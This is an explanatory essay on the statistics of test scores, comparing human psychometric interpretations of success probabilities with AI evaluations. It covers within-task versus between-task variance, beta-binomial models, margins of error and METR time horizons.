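Only the top row satisfies local homogeneity, and an ordinary test reveals only the middle column.

*Local Homogeneity in Latent Trait Models* (Ellis and van den Wollenberg, 1993) proved that the rest of the statistical model doesn't guarantee local homogeneity, as Borsboom and colleagues report. It is an additional assumption, which someone can accept or reject while keeping all the others. No one can test it, because it concerns what would happen in repetitions with brainwashing in between.

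Borsboom and colleagues conclude that the link between a group's percentage and each member's chance is "little more than an article of faith". They argue that the usual models explain why people differ from one another but almost nothing about what goes on inside any one person. To support a claim about individuals, they say, researchers would have to include the individual's own processes in the model. Weinberger objected in 2015 that if a trait such as intelligence causes test results at all, it must do so within the person. Borsboom's reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, credited Weinberger with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind these models are.

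Many psychometricians have not committed to one answer. Lord and Novick's textbook contains the story of Mr Brown, but its chapter *Some Latent Trait Models* allows the probability of a correct answer to range over persons alone or over persons and repetitions together. Van der Linden points out that elsewhere in the book, Lord and Novick treat each person's answer to an item as fixed in order to simplify their thinking, and say they don't expect this to lead to wrong conclusions.

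### What panelists have in mind

The wording of the bookmark method is also ambiguous, since "67 percent of the time" fits either reading. The National Academies Press chapter on the 2004 panels first frames the test as whether an individual with basic skills would have a 67 percent chance of answering "this question" correctly, then as whether the individual would be likely to answer "a question measuring these specific skills two out of three times".

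The restatement changes the form of the number, but it also replaces "this question", the item on the page, with "a question measuring these specific skills", which could be any of several similar items. A reader who can always write a letter about a wrong bill or a late delivery, but never one about an insurance claim, gets two out of three such letters right. Her performance on any one letter isn't random, so this is a third possibility, in which the chance comes from picking the item. The reader resembles model B, which always succeeds on some tasks and never on others. (Chen and colleagues also mention an "item sampling" rationale for item response models.)

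Testers could remove the ambiguity by asking panelists to picture 100 borderline readers who each try the item once, and to judge whether at least 67 would succeed. Panelists would then be using the random sampling interpretation. This may also be closer to what teachers know, since they see many learners attempt a task but rarely see one learner attempt the same task dozens of times without learning from it.

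The method's developers have asked whether panelists understand the response probability, absorb it and use it, and whether people's existing idea of mastery corresponds to a particular percentage. The 2004 comparison of 50, 67 and 80 per cent doesn't show whether panelists imagined one person trying repeatedly or a roomful of people, because a higher percentage calls for an earlier bookmark in either case.

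### Why the cut score is the same

Testers can usually leave the question open because their calculation uses only the share of people at each ability level who answer an item correctly. All three groups in the table above have the same share of correct answers, so testers would put the item at the same place on the scale for each group.

The made-up item gave a cut score of 485 when the response probability was two thirds. On the stochastic subject reading, a person who scores 485 would get this item right in two thirds of her memory-free attempts. On the random sampling reading, two thirds of the people who score 485 get it right. The same bookmark gives the same cut score on either reading, though the wording could affect the result if it led panelists to put the bookmark on a different item.

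The readings lead to different conclusions in a few other uses of tests. Some testers treat a test as a random draw from a large pool of items and use the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in repeated independent trials, to decide how many items they need. Van der Linden argues that if a person's answers are fixed, the binomial distribution applies to any mixture of easy and hard items, because drawing an item is like drawing a red or white marble from a vase. He argues that if the person's answers vary by chance, the items must all be equally hard for that person.

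Resits are a more familiar case. A candidate with a two-in-three chance of getting each item right on a 40-item test has an expected score of about 27. If she could sit the same test again with no memory of it, her score would typically differ from 27 by about three marks, whereas a candidate whose answers are fixed would get the same score every time. The first candidate could fail narrowly and then pass the resit without having learned anything.

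## What changes when the test-taker is an AI model?

Because an AI model starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, evaluators could repeat a task to measure the model's chance of success on it. They can't do this with people, who remember earlier attempts. But published success rates for AI models usually average over many tasks, and the difficulty scale for those tasks usually comes from people, so a figure such as "67 per cent" can refer to three different averages.

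| Average over | What stays fixed | What "67 per cent" means | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One item, and the people's ability | About 67 in 100 people of this ability answer the item correctly | Calibration of a human test |
| Runs | One model and one task | About 67 in 100 runs at this task succeed (p_i = 0.67) | Many runs of the same task |
| Tasks | One model, and the tasks' nominal difficulty | The model's per-task success rates have a mean of 0.67 (μ = 0.67) | Most AI evaluations |

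The statement that a model "has a 67 per cent chance on this task" is a claim about its average over repeated runs of that task, and neither of the other averages establishes it. If a model averages 67 per cent on four-hour programming tasks and a company gives it one picked at random from the same pool, 67 per cent is a fair estimate of its chance of success before anyone looks at the task. Its chance on that particular task could still be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent.

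NIST's *New Report*, a summary of work by the US standards institute, describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83 per cent on each of two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and one about whether logical statements are valid. On the table questions, the models were more consistent from run to run, but their average success rate over runs differed more from question to question.

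METR's time horizons don't involve an average over people. The human times come only from successful attempts because, as METR (2026) explains, people often failed for irrelevant reasons. So a two-hour label doesn't show what share of experts would succeed, and it provides no human success rate to compare with a model's 67 per cent on two-hour tasks.

### When the averages agree

The three averages are equal when two conditions hold. First, success depends only on the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty. Second, the human difficulty scale ranks tasks in the right order for the AI, and tasks at the same point on the scale are equally hard for the AI.

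The one-parameter model from human testing shows why. In that model, the chance of success depends only on θ − b, ability minus difficulty. For example, the chance is two thirds when θ − b is 0.69. Under both conditions, the chance is the same for every person of ability θ, every run of an AI model of ability θ, and every task of difficulty b, so averaging over people, runs or tasks doesn't change it.

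Now drop the condition about the human scale. Say that each task is harder or easier for the model than its human difficulty suggests, by an amount d_i:

p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b − d_i)))

With d_i = 2 on half of the tasks and −2 on the other half, the model succeeds in 21 per cent of its runs on each of the harder tasks and 94 per cent on each of the easier ones. The average over tasks is 57 per cent, a rate that the model has on none of them. (It is also lower than the original two thirds, which affects time horizons.)

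The scale in a human test comes from the test-takers' own answers, so it fits them better than the scale in an AI evaluation, which comes from humans but is applied to AI models.

### Hard for people, easy for a model

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) directly compared how difficult questions are for humans and for AI models. They gave 21 models questions from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. The human difficulty data came from real test-takers, including more than 300 medical students for each medical question. To measure difficulty for AI, they treated the models as a class of students and fitted the one-parameter model to their answers.

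The rank correlation between human and AI difficulty was 0.13 for the medical questions and between 0.30 and 0.39 for the other three sets. (It would be 1 if both put the questions in the same order and about 0 if the orders were unrelated.) Of the third of medical questions that people found hardest, 70.4 per cent were each solved by over 90 per cent of the models, compared with 75.6 per cent of all the medical questions. The questions that were hardest for people were therefore barely harder than the rest for the models.

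Such high scores also make the correlations hard to interpret, because little variation is left to correlate with anything when nearly every model solves most of the questions. The SAT questions also have only three human difficulty levels, which limits how closely two rankings can agree. But even on SAT mathematics, where nearly half of the questions were below the ceiling, the correlation is only 0.39.

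In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used far more models, between 4,354 and 5,870 on each of six benchmarks. They compared AI difficulty with measures such as school grade, question length and the number of reasoning steps, and mostly found little or no positive correlation. Even the better measures were inconsistent across benchmarks. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with AI difficulty on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another.

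Most of these measures are only proxies for human difficulty, since a long question may be easy, so the result is weaker evidence than the exam data. But Kordi and colleagues also tested newer models that were not used to estimate AI difficulty, and these models' accuracy fell steadily as the estimated difficulty rose. The order of difficulty therefore seems to be partly shared across models, and the human measures mostly don't capture it.

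Expert judgement predicts difficulty for models somewhat better in competition mathematics. *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.52 between human-rated difficulty and models' average accuracy, and of 0.34 between human ratings and a difficulty scale fitted to 35 models' responses. On a set of graduate-level science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty labels and difficulty for 22 models, and noted that the labels may not be accurate for people either.

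Few questions in the exams were easy for people but very hard for models. In each of the four sets, most models failed at most 1.3 per cent of the third of questions that people found easiest. Such mismatches are easier to find in other kinds of work. METR reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for its software tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. A set of one-hour tasks that mixed programming with clicking through unfamiliar software could therefore include some tasks that a model nearly always completes and others that it almost never completes.

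Human time predicts a model's success better within METR's own tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6, so each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if this factor is below 1.28 for more than half of the models. This rule might exclude SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found that a job's price, which should track the hours an engineer needs, didn't correlate with a model's success.

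METR's rule is sensible, because a horizon means little where human time doesn't predict success. The rule also limits the published horizons to areas where human time predicts success at least moderately well. Even there, success rates may differ widely between tasks of the same length.

Errors in the human data may account for part of that spread. Most of METR's longer tasks have estimated rather than measured times, and the tasks that people did attempt usually have few attempts. If a task labelled "four hours" really takes people two, a model may do unusually well on it even if the task is no easier for AI than for humans. The task will still add to between-task heterogeneity, because that is measured relative to the labelled time.

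### Wiping the model's memory

With people, testers had to imagine washing Mr Brown's brain between questions. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that with a fixed model an evaluator can start a new session with the same prompt and sampling rules. Evaluators can therefore run the experiment described by Holland's "stochastic subject" reading, in which 67 per cent is a single test-taker's chance of success. They can also check whether a model has the same chance on all tasks of equal nominal difficulty, whereas the corresponding assumption about people is untestable.

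Running a model on a task more times gives a better estimate of its chance of success. But a thousand runs of one model are like one person taking a test a thousand times, so they don't show how other models would do.

Takayama and Shimizu also warn that separate sessions don't guarantee independent results, because runs can share a fault that has nothing to do with the model's memory. Suppose a task needs a download server that is down one day in ten. A model that succeeds whenever the server works has a 90 per cent success rate over many days. But if an evaluator starts six runs on the same day, all six will succeed or all six will fail, so the measured rate will be either 100 per cent or zero. Six runs on six different days would give a better estimate.

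With Mr Brown, it was unclear which conditions should vary between rounds. An evaluator faces the same choice but can control more of the conditions, for instance by recording the memory limit or spreading runs over busy and quiet hours. METR often has to restart runs because the infrastructure has broken or a task needs fixing.

A permanent fault, such as a scoring program that rejects correct answers, is a property of the task. The model's success rate on that task is zero, because the definition of a task includes its scoring, but that rate doesn't measure the model's ability. More runs won't reveal the fault, since broken and impossible tasks both produce only failures. METR gives broken tasks as one reason it can't measure 99 per cent horizons. If 2 per cent of the tasks are broken, even a perfect model will score 98 per cent, and the method will estimate a 99 per cent horizon of zero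 for every model.

### Does a new wording make a new task?

A task has fixed instructions, so strictly, rewording a prompt makes a new task, though few people would say that a typo turns one mathematics problem into another. Results can therefore vary between wordings of the same problem, as well as between runs of the same wording and between problems. For example, a model might always solve a problem under two wordings and never under a third. Its average success rate over the three wordings would be 67 per cent, even though repeating any one of them would always give the same result.

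To measure this layer, evaluators need a rule for when two wordings pose the same problem. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept a change if it leaves the correct answer the same and removes no information needed to find it. They added typos and extra spaces, padded prompts with punctuation, and paraphrased questions from eight benchmarks. Human annotators and a language model checked samples of the changed questions, and 99.8 per cent of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

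The models' results changed much more than the questions' meaning did. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging kind of word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points and that of GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, by 9.3 points. Romanou and colleagues then split the variance in each model's results into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. The latter made up roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than about 25 per cent for the two commercial ones.

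These shares are upper limits for the effect of wording, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. If a model answered the original correctly and the version with a typo incorrectly, the typo may have caused the change, or the model's answers may simply vary between runs of the same question.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separated the two by running each version several times. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, wording accounted for only 2.7 per cent of the variance, and accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across four versions of the prompt. That 2.7 per cent is a share of the uncertainty in the average score over 200 questions. Romanou and colleagues' percentage measures something different, so the two results need not conflict. If a new wording makes some questions easier and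 others harder, most of the effect cancels out in the average, but the model's chance on each question can still change. The differences between Messing's prompts were also milder than those introduced by filling a prompt with typos.

Messing's stricter rule counts prompts as equivalent only if they have the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. A fifth version of the MMLU prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ran on and got cut off. Messing excluded this version, but if he had included it and counted those responses as wrong, the share of variance due to wording would have been 70 per cent. Deciding whether one prompt counts as the same task can therefore change the apparent effect of wording from negligible to dominant.

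For agents, Messing treats a change of scaffold as a change of prompt, because the scaffold sets the instructions and tools. He reanalysed 22,198 runs of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The published margins of error, which cover only repeated runs of the same tasks, distinguish the two models in four of the 16 pairs that are next to each other in the ranking. When Messing allows for differences between tasks and scaffolds, the margins no longer distinguish the models in any of these pairs.

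Even a faithful rewording can change how hard a problem is for a model. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested 102 smaller models on 250 mathematics problems in eleven languages. A translated problem has the same answer and, if the translator is careful, the same information. The agreement between the eleven difficulty rankings was 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and values near 0 mean chance agreement. Some problems kept nearly the same rank in every language, while others moved across almost the whole range.

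There is probably no single correct rule. Someone who always sends a model the same automated prompt needs the success rate for that wording, while someone whose staff phrase the request differently needs the average rate across wordings. Either rate could be 67 per cent, so an evaluator has to state which one they are reporting.

### Using the model's own probabilities

On multiple-choice questions, evaluators can sometimes estimate a model's chance of answering correctly without repeated runs. If the model has to reply immediately with a letter, it computes a probability for each possible letter before the software picks one. The evaluator can read these probabilities and rescale them so that the options add up to 1. A model might give 0.67 to the correct option. If the evaluator instead estimated that number by scoring answers as right or wrong, the estimate would still typically be off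 by nearly 5 percentage points after 100 runs.

Takayama and Shimizu propose fitting IRT to these probabilities, together with right-or-wrong answers from models whose probabilities aren't available. Their formula for the expected result is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.702a(θ − b)))

where a is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. In their simulations, adding 50 models with known probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong answers improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models of the right-or-wrong kind. This advantage depends on the assumption that the two kinds of data have the same average and that the probabilities vary less around it.

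The probability that a model gives to the correct option is an average over runs, because it is the share of runs that would succeed if the software sampled a letter according to the model's probabilities. The mean of this probability over many questions is an average over tasks. The fitted curve is closest to the average over people, with models in place of people, because it gives the expected result on one question for models of a given ability. To find one model's chance of answering one question correctly, an evaluator should use that model's own probability, since the curve averages over differences between models of equal ability.

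These probabilities apply only to the settings that produced them. If a model gives 0.6 to the correct option on every question, it will get 60 per cent right when the software samples its answers and 100 per cent at temperature zero. Takayama and Shimizu found a gap of this kind in MMLU results for 22 models in two public collections. The average probability of the correct answer in one collection was systematically lower than the accuracy in the other, which used temperature zero. When they replaced each probability with the model's top choice, most of the gap disappeared. The assumption that both kinds of data have the same average therefore fails for these records, although differences in prompts may explain part of the gap.

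The method is also hard to extend beyond short answers. Takayama and Shimizu note that a token's probability under one prompt may differ from a model's chance of reaching the right answer when it reasons first. An agent that spends an hour fixing a program produces thousands of tokens, and no single token's probability is the probability that the program will work. For tasks like that, evaluators still have to run the agent repeatedly and count its successes.

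## How can the two kinds of variation be measured separately?

Evaluators can split the variation in results into a part within tasks and a part between tasks by running each task several times and counting the successes. Miller set out this split for language-model tests in 2024, and Wang developed it in 2025 into formulas that work with few runs per task. Wang notes that statisticians have long used the same idea under the name "analysis of variance".

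### Splitting the variance

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose someone picks a task at random, runs the model on it once, and scores the run 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean score is μ. A success lies 1 − μ from the mean and happens with probability μ, and a failure lies μ from the mean and happens with probability 1 − μ, so the variance is

μ(1 − μ)² + (1 − μ)μ² = μ(1 − μ)

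The same reasoning on a single task gives a variance of p_i(1 − p_i). Write E for an average over tasks. The average variance within tasks is

E[p_i(1 − p_i)] = μ − E[p_i²]

and the variance of the per-task success rates is

Var(p_i) = E[p_i²] − μ²

Adding these two lines cancels E[p_i²] and leaves

μ(1 − μ) = Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]

The first term on the right is between-task heterogeneity and the second is within-task randomness. (Wang calls them "data variance" and "prediction variance".) The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total that lies between tasks:

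ρ = Var(p_i) / (μ(1 − μ))

Models A and B both have μ = 0.67 and a total variance of 0.67 × 0.33, or 0.22. Every p_i of model A is 0.67, so Var(p_i) is 0 and ρ is 0. Every p_i of model B is 0 or 1, so p_i(1 − p_i) is 0 on every task. All the variance therefore lies between tasks, and ρ is 1. A model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time on half its tasks and 10 per cent on the other half has μ = 0.5, a between-task variance of 0.4² = 0.16 and a within-task variance of 0.09. Its ρ is 0.16 / 0.25, or 0.64.

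The word "correlation" fits because ρ is also the correlation between the results of two runs at the same task. Researchers in medicine and human testing have long used it to check, for example, whether two raters agree about the same patients. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) propose that evaluators of AI agents report ρ with the success rate.

ρ depends on the tasks as well as the model. If evaluators add 100 trivial tasks to model A's 100, and it always succeeds on the new ones, its ρ rises from 0 to 0.20, although its results on the original tasks are as random as before. To measure how much success rates differ among tasks of the same nominal difficulty, evaluators therefore have to calculate ρ within a band of difficulty.

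### Why one run per task can't reveal the split

Running models A and B once per task on freshly drawn tasks can't distinguish them from each other or from any mixture of the two with the same mean. Each run succeeds with probability μ, and the runs are independent because each uses a separately drawn task. The results therefore have the same distribution as tosses of a single coin that lands heads with probability μ, whatever the individual p_i are, so no analysis of them can recover ρ.

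A second run at each task is enough. The chance of one success and one failure on task i is 2p_i(1 − p_i). If D is the average of this over tasks, the formulas above give

D = 2(1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ)

ρ = 1 − D / (2μ(1 − μ))

An evaluator can estimate both D and μ from the two runs. If a model succeeds in 67 per cent of its runs and its two results differ on 20 of 100 tasks, then μ is 0.67, D is 0.20, and ρ is about 1 − 0.20/(2 × 0.67 × 0.33), or 0.55.

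Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, give an example with coins. Someone flips each coin in a large collection twice, and the four outcomes (two heads, heads then tails, tails then heads, two tails) each occur for about a quarter of the coins. Almost all of the coins must then be almost exactly fair, because a mixture of biased coins would produce more matching pairs. In the formula, D and μ are both one half and ρ is 0. We can therefore learn a lot about the collection from a great many pairs of flips, even though each pair gives very little information about its coin.

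Tian and colleagues also prove that t runs per task give information only about the averages of p_i, p_i² and so on up to the t-th power. Two runs therefore give the mean and variance of the success rates but not their full distribution. For example, one model might succeed 90.3 per cent of the time on half of the tasks and 9.7 per cent of the time on the rest. Another might always succeed on 32.5 per cent of the tasks, never succeed on another 32.5 per cent and succeed half the time on the remaining 35 per cent. Both have μ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.65. Their average cubes also match, because both distributions are symmetrical, so three runs per task couldn't distinguish the two models, but four could, given enough tasks.

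### Why a few runs exaggerate the differences between tasks

Counting the tasks that a model "always" or "never" completes overstates ρ, because some tasks have uniform results by chance. A task with p_i = 0.9 has a 43 per cent chance of eight successes in eight runs (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The model with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 would succeed in all eight runs or fail in all eight on about 43 tasks out of 100, though none of its results are certain.

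The same bias affects the variance of the observed task scores. A task's observed score is its number of successes divided by the number of runs, K. The scores vary because the p_i differ, and also because K runs give only a rough estimate of each p_i. Averaging over K independent runs divides the within-task variance by K, so

variance of observed scores / (μ(1 − μ)) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

For model A, whose true ρ is 0, the ratio is 0.5 with two runs per task and 0.125 with eight. Writing R for the observed ratio and solving for ρ gives the correction:

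ρ = (KR − 1) / (K − 1)

The model with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 would have an R of about 0.685 after eight runs per task, and the correction brings this back to 0.64. (For a model like A the corrected figure will sometimes come out slightly below zero by chance, which just means that the data show no sign of heterogeneity.)

Miller's procedure corrects the within-task part by dividing by K − 1 instead of K, but calculates the between-task part directly from the observed scores, without a correction. This matters little when there are many runs, as Miller assumes. Wang corrects both parts and explains why adding tasks can't replace the correction. Every task's contribution errs in the same direction, so averaging over more tasks converges to the wrong value. Wang tested this on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, by estimating how much the difference between two models' success rates varied from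 question to question. With five runs per question and no correction, the estimate was typically off by 70 per cent, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

The bias is visible in published results. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, and recalculated ρ using fewer runs. Their estimates fall steadily with more runs, which they attribute to regression to the mean. Their formula suggests a more specific cause, since it uses the variance of the observed scores without subtracting the part due to having few runs. The "expected" columns show the estimates that this omission alone would produce, calculated from each model's 64-run figure.

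| Runs per question | GPT-4o, reported ρ | GPT-4o, expected | GPT-5, reported ρ | GPT-5, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 4 | 0.382 | 0.402 | 0.658 | 0.659 |
| 8 | 0.341 | 0.353 | 0.636 | 0.643 |
| 16 | 0.322 | 0.326 | 0.631 | 0.635 |
| 64 | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.629 | 0.629 |

The match is close except for GPT-4o's two-run figure, though with only 26 questions, chance could have affected the results. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that evaluators need at least 32 runs per question on complex tasks for ρ to stabilize. Much of the change in ρ before that point comes from the bias shrinking as runs are added, so a corrected estimate should need fewer runs.

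Comparing runs question by question measures run-to-run variation much more precisely than the common method of repeating the whole benchmark and seeing how much the total score changes. Wang simulated 100 questions with five runs each, with every result decided by a fair coin toss, and estimated the within-task variance both ways. The estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the question-by-question estimate.

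### The beta-binomial model

The standard way to fit both kinds of variation at once is the beta-binomial model, which has two layers. In the first, each task's p_i comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. In the second, the runs at that task are independent and each succeeds with probability p_i. The beta distribution has

μ = α / (α + β)

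Var(p_i) = μ(1 − μ) / (α + β + 1)

and dividing the variance by μ(1 − μ) gives

ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1)

When α + β is large, the curve is a narrow hump around μ and the model resembles model A. When α + β is close to 0, most of the curve's area is near 0 and 1, and the model resembles model B. When α = β = 1, the curve is flat, so every success rate is equally common and ρ is one third.

The probability of s successes in K runs at a randomly drawn task is

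P(s) = C(K, s) × B(s + α, K − s + β) / B(α, β)

where C(K, s) is the number of ways to choose which s runs succeed and B is the beta function, which any statistics package can compute. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, choose the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. This needs no separate correction for few runs, because the second layer already allows for them. It also works when some tasks have more runs than others. Kazdan and colleagues do assume that every attempt starts afresh with the same p_i, which rules out agents that learn from their earlier failures.

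With μ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.65, α and β are both about 0.27. Over eight runs at each of 100 tasks, the fitted curve predicts about 28 tasks with eight successes, 28 with none and 44 with mixed results. The two models that we couldn't tell apart with three runs have the same μ and ρ, but we would expect eight successes on about 22 tasks for the first and about 33 for the second. Comparing the curve's predictions with the actual counts is a simple way to check whether a beta curve fits the data.

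A beta curve won't always fit, because it can't have a separate clump of impossible tasks next to a smooth spread of feasible ones. Wang suggests setting the success rate p_i to 0 for questions that every model fails and using the beta curve for the rest. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) fits the distribution of success rates without assuming any shape, and credits the problem to a 1969 paper by Lord. NIST uses generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty as well as the two parts of the variance. NIST reports that these models often give tighter margins of error than simple averages but require more assumptions, some of which can be checked against the data.

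A fitted curve also improves the estimate for each task. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits one beta distribution to a model's results on 57 problems and then updates it with the results on each problem. After s successes in K runs, the estimate of p_i becomes

(α + s) / (α + β + K)

If α and β are both 0.27, eight successes in eight runs give an estimated success rate of 0.97 for the task, instead of 1. If they are both 5 (so ρ is only 0.09), the same record gives 0.72. The second estimate is lower because a perfect record on one task is more likely to be luck when the model has a middling success rate on nearly all the others.

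*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) lets the mean of the beta distribution vary by question, using a separate prediction of the model's chance of success. The distribution's spread then reflects only the differences between questions that the prediction missed. An evaluator could do the same with nominal difficulty by letting the mean, μ, fall as human time rises. This would give a ρ for tasks of equal length without sorting them into bands.

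### Three margins of error for one score

Suppose a model attempts each of 100 tasks eight times, with an average success rate of 0.5 and a ρ of 0.65. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.1625 is between tasks and 0.0875 is within them. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, can take three values.

| Treatment of the data | Calculation | Standard error | 95% margin |
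|---|---|---|---|
| Only these 100 tasks matter | √(0.0875/800) | 0.010 | ±2 points |
| The tasks are a sample from a population | √(0.1625/100 + 0.0875/800) | 0.042 | ±8 points |
| All 800 runs are independent (wrong) | √(0.25/800) | 0.018 | ±3.5 points |

The first figure concerns the average score the model would get if we ran these 100 tasks forever, which NIST calls "benchmark accuracy". Because the tasks stay the same, only the randomness within them can change the score. This is the right figure for checking whether a software update has changed a model's results on the same tasks. Wang's example from human testing is a driving theory test with published questions, where the aim is to know those particular answers.

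The second applies to the model's average success rate on all tasks of this kind, which NIST calls "generalized accuracy". Another 100 tasks might have been easier or harder for the model, and repeating the first 100 does not reduce that uncertainty. Suppose a safety policy sets a threshold at 45 per cent of all four-hour programming tasks. The measured 50 per cent is nearly five standard errors above the threshold for the 100 tasks tested, but only 1.2 above it for all such tasks. The evaluator can be confident that the model exceeds the threshold on the tasks tested, but much less confident that it does so on four-hour programming tasks in general.

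The third figure is too large for the fixed tasks because it includes differences between them, which don't change from one repetition to the next. It is also too small for the population because it treats eight runs at one task as if they were runs at eight independent tasks. These 800 runs estimate the population average about as precisely as single runs at 144 different tasks would.

Miller warns against pooling runs in this way. He recommends calculating one score per task and dividing the variance of those scores by the number of tasks, which gives 0.042 here. This needs no correction for few runs, because the extra variance belongs in the standard error and is a problem only when someone mistakes it for a difference between tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues include the pooled formula in their recommendations, but they don't seem to have used it for their results. For GPT-4o on GAIA's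 easiest level, with 53 questions and 64 runs per question, the formula would give a margin of ±1.4 points, but they report ±8.7, which agrees with the spread between questions.

Even the second figure can be too small, since it assumes the tasks were drawn independently from the population. Benchmark tasks often come in families, such as several bugs in one program, and a model that can do one task in a family can probably do the others. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the shared passages, compared with 0.44 without. If the designers picked tasks because they were interesting or easy to score, no formula can measure how far those tasks differ from the ones that matter.

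### More tasks or more runs?

An evaluator with a fixed budget of runs has to decide how to spread them. With N tasks, K runs at each and a total of NK runs, the squared standard error for the population is

Var(p_i)/N + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(NK)

The total number of runs, NK, is fixed, so the second term is the same however the evaluator divides them. As Mustahsan and colleagues point out, only the first term depends on this division, and it shrinks as N grows. The table shows this for 800 runs with μ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.65. The last column gives the approximate error in ρ if the success rates follow a beta distribution.

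| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of μ | Standard error of ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 0.018 | cannot estimate ρ |
| 400 | 2 | 0.023 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.042 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 32 | 0.081 | 0.08 |

A new task provides a new success rate p_i and a new run, whereas a repeat provides only a new run. With 800 runs, the best plan for estimating μ alone is therefore to run 800 tasks once each, but that plan can't be used to estimate ρ. Running 400 tasks twice each loses little accuracy in μ and estimates ρ about as well as running 100 tasks eight times each. Repeating a few tasks many times gives worse estimates of both μ and ρ, but it is the only way to learn much about the success rate on a particular task.

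The table assumes that adding a task takes no more work than adding a run, which is rarely true. Someone has to write and check each task, and for a time horizon, people also have to attempt it or estimate how long it takes. When no more tasks are available, more runs can still reduce the standard error, but by less and less. With 100 tasks and a ρ of 0.65, the standard error is 0.050 with one run per task and 0.042 with eight, and more runs can't bring it below 0.040. Miller's rule is to stop adding runs once the within-task variance divided by K is small compared with the variance between tasks. In this example, it is about an eighth of the between-task variance with four runs.

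## How much of the variation in AI results lies within tasks?

When OpenAI's GPT-5 attempts software tasks of about the same length, probably between 30 and 40 per cent of the variation in its results lies within tasks. This estimate is based on METR's figures for its GPT-5 agent on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always completed about a third of these tasks, never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

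### From thirds to a ρ

METR doesn't convert these thirds into an intraclass correlation (ρ, the share of the variance that lies between tasks), but they allow a rough estimate. The agent's horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes falls within this range of task lengths, so its average success rate there should be close to 0.5, which makes the total variance about 0.25. If every task in the mixed third scored 0.5, the variance of the observed scores would be ⅔ × 0.5² = 0.167, or 67 per cent of the total. Correcting for having only six runs per task lowers this to a ρ of 0.60.

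The mixed scores might instead range evenly from just above 0 to just below 1, which would raise ρ. The number of runs per task also affects ρ slightly. METR's main page gives six, while a March 2026 METR note on the modelling behind its horizons says eight is typical. The table shows ρ under each combination.

| Scores in the mixed third | Six runs per task | Eight runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| All one half | 0.60 | 0.62 |
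| Evenly spread | 0.69 | 0.71 |

A beta-binomial model that reproduces the thirds with six runs has a ρ of 0.70, near the top of this range.

The thirds are approximate, and they come from a small part of a suite of about 230 tasks whose lengths run from one second to more than 20 hours. Differences in length within the range of 90 minutes to 3 hours hardly affect the result. On METR's average slope, the success rate would fall from about 57 per cent for the shortest of these tasks to 43 per cent for the longest, which accounts for less than 0.01 of ρ.

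Errors in the human times probably matter more. METR's note estimates that 80 per cent of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of expert estimates within a factor of four. With the same slope, errors that large would produce a ρ of about 0.1 by themselves. So some tasks that GPT-5 always completes may be shorter than their labelled lengths.

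### Where 0.1 comes from

METR's note also contains a much lower ρ of 0.1, which was set by hand rather than measured. The note refits the time horizons with several alternative models to see how much they change. One is a beta-binomial model in which tasks of the same length have different success rates. The variance of those rates is fixed at 0.1 × p(1 − p), where p is the predicted average, so ρ is 0.1 at every length.

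With a ρ of 0.1 and an average success rate of one half, only about 9 per cent of tasks would show six successes or six failures in six runs. According to METR's answer for GPT-5, the figure is about two thirds. The note gives no evidence for 0.1, and its author says he didn't spend much time on each alternative, so it would be a mistake to quote 0.1 as METR's finding about how models behave.

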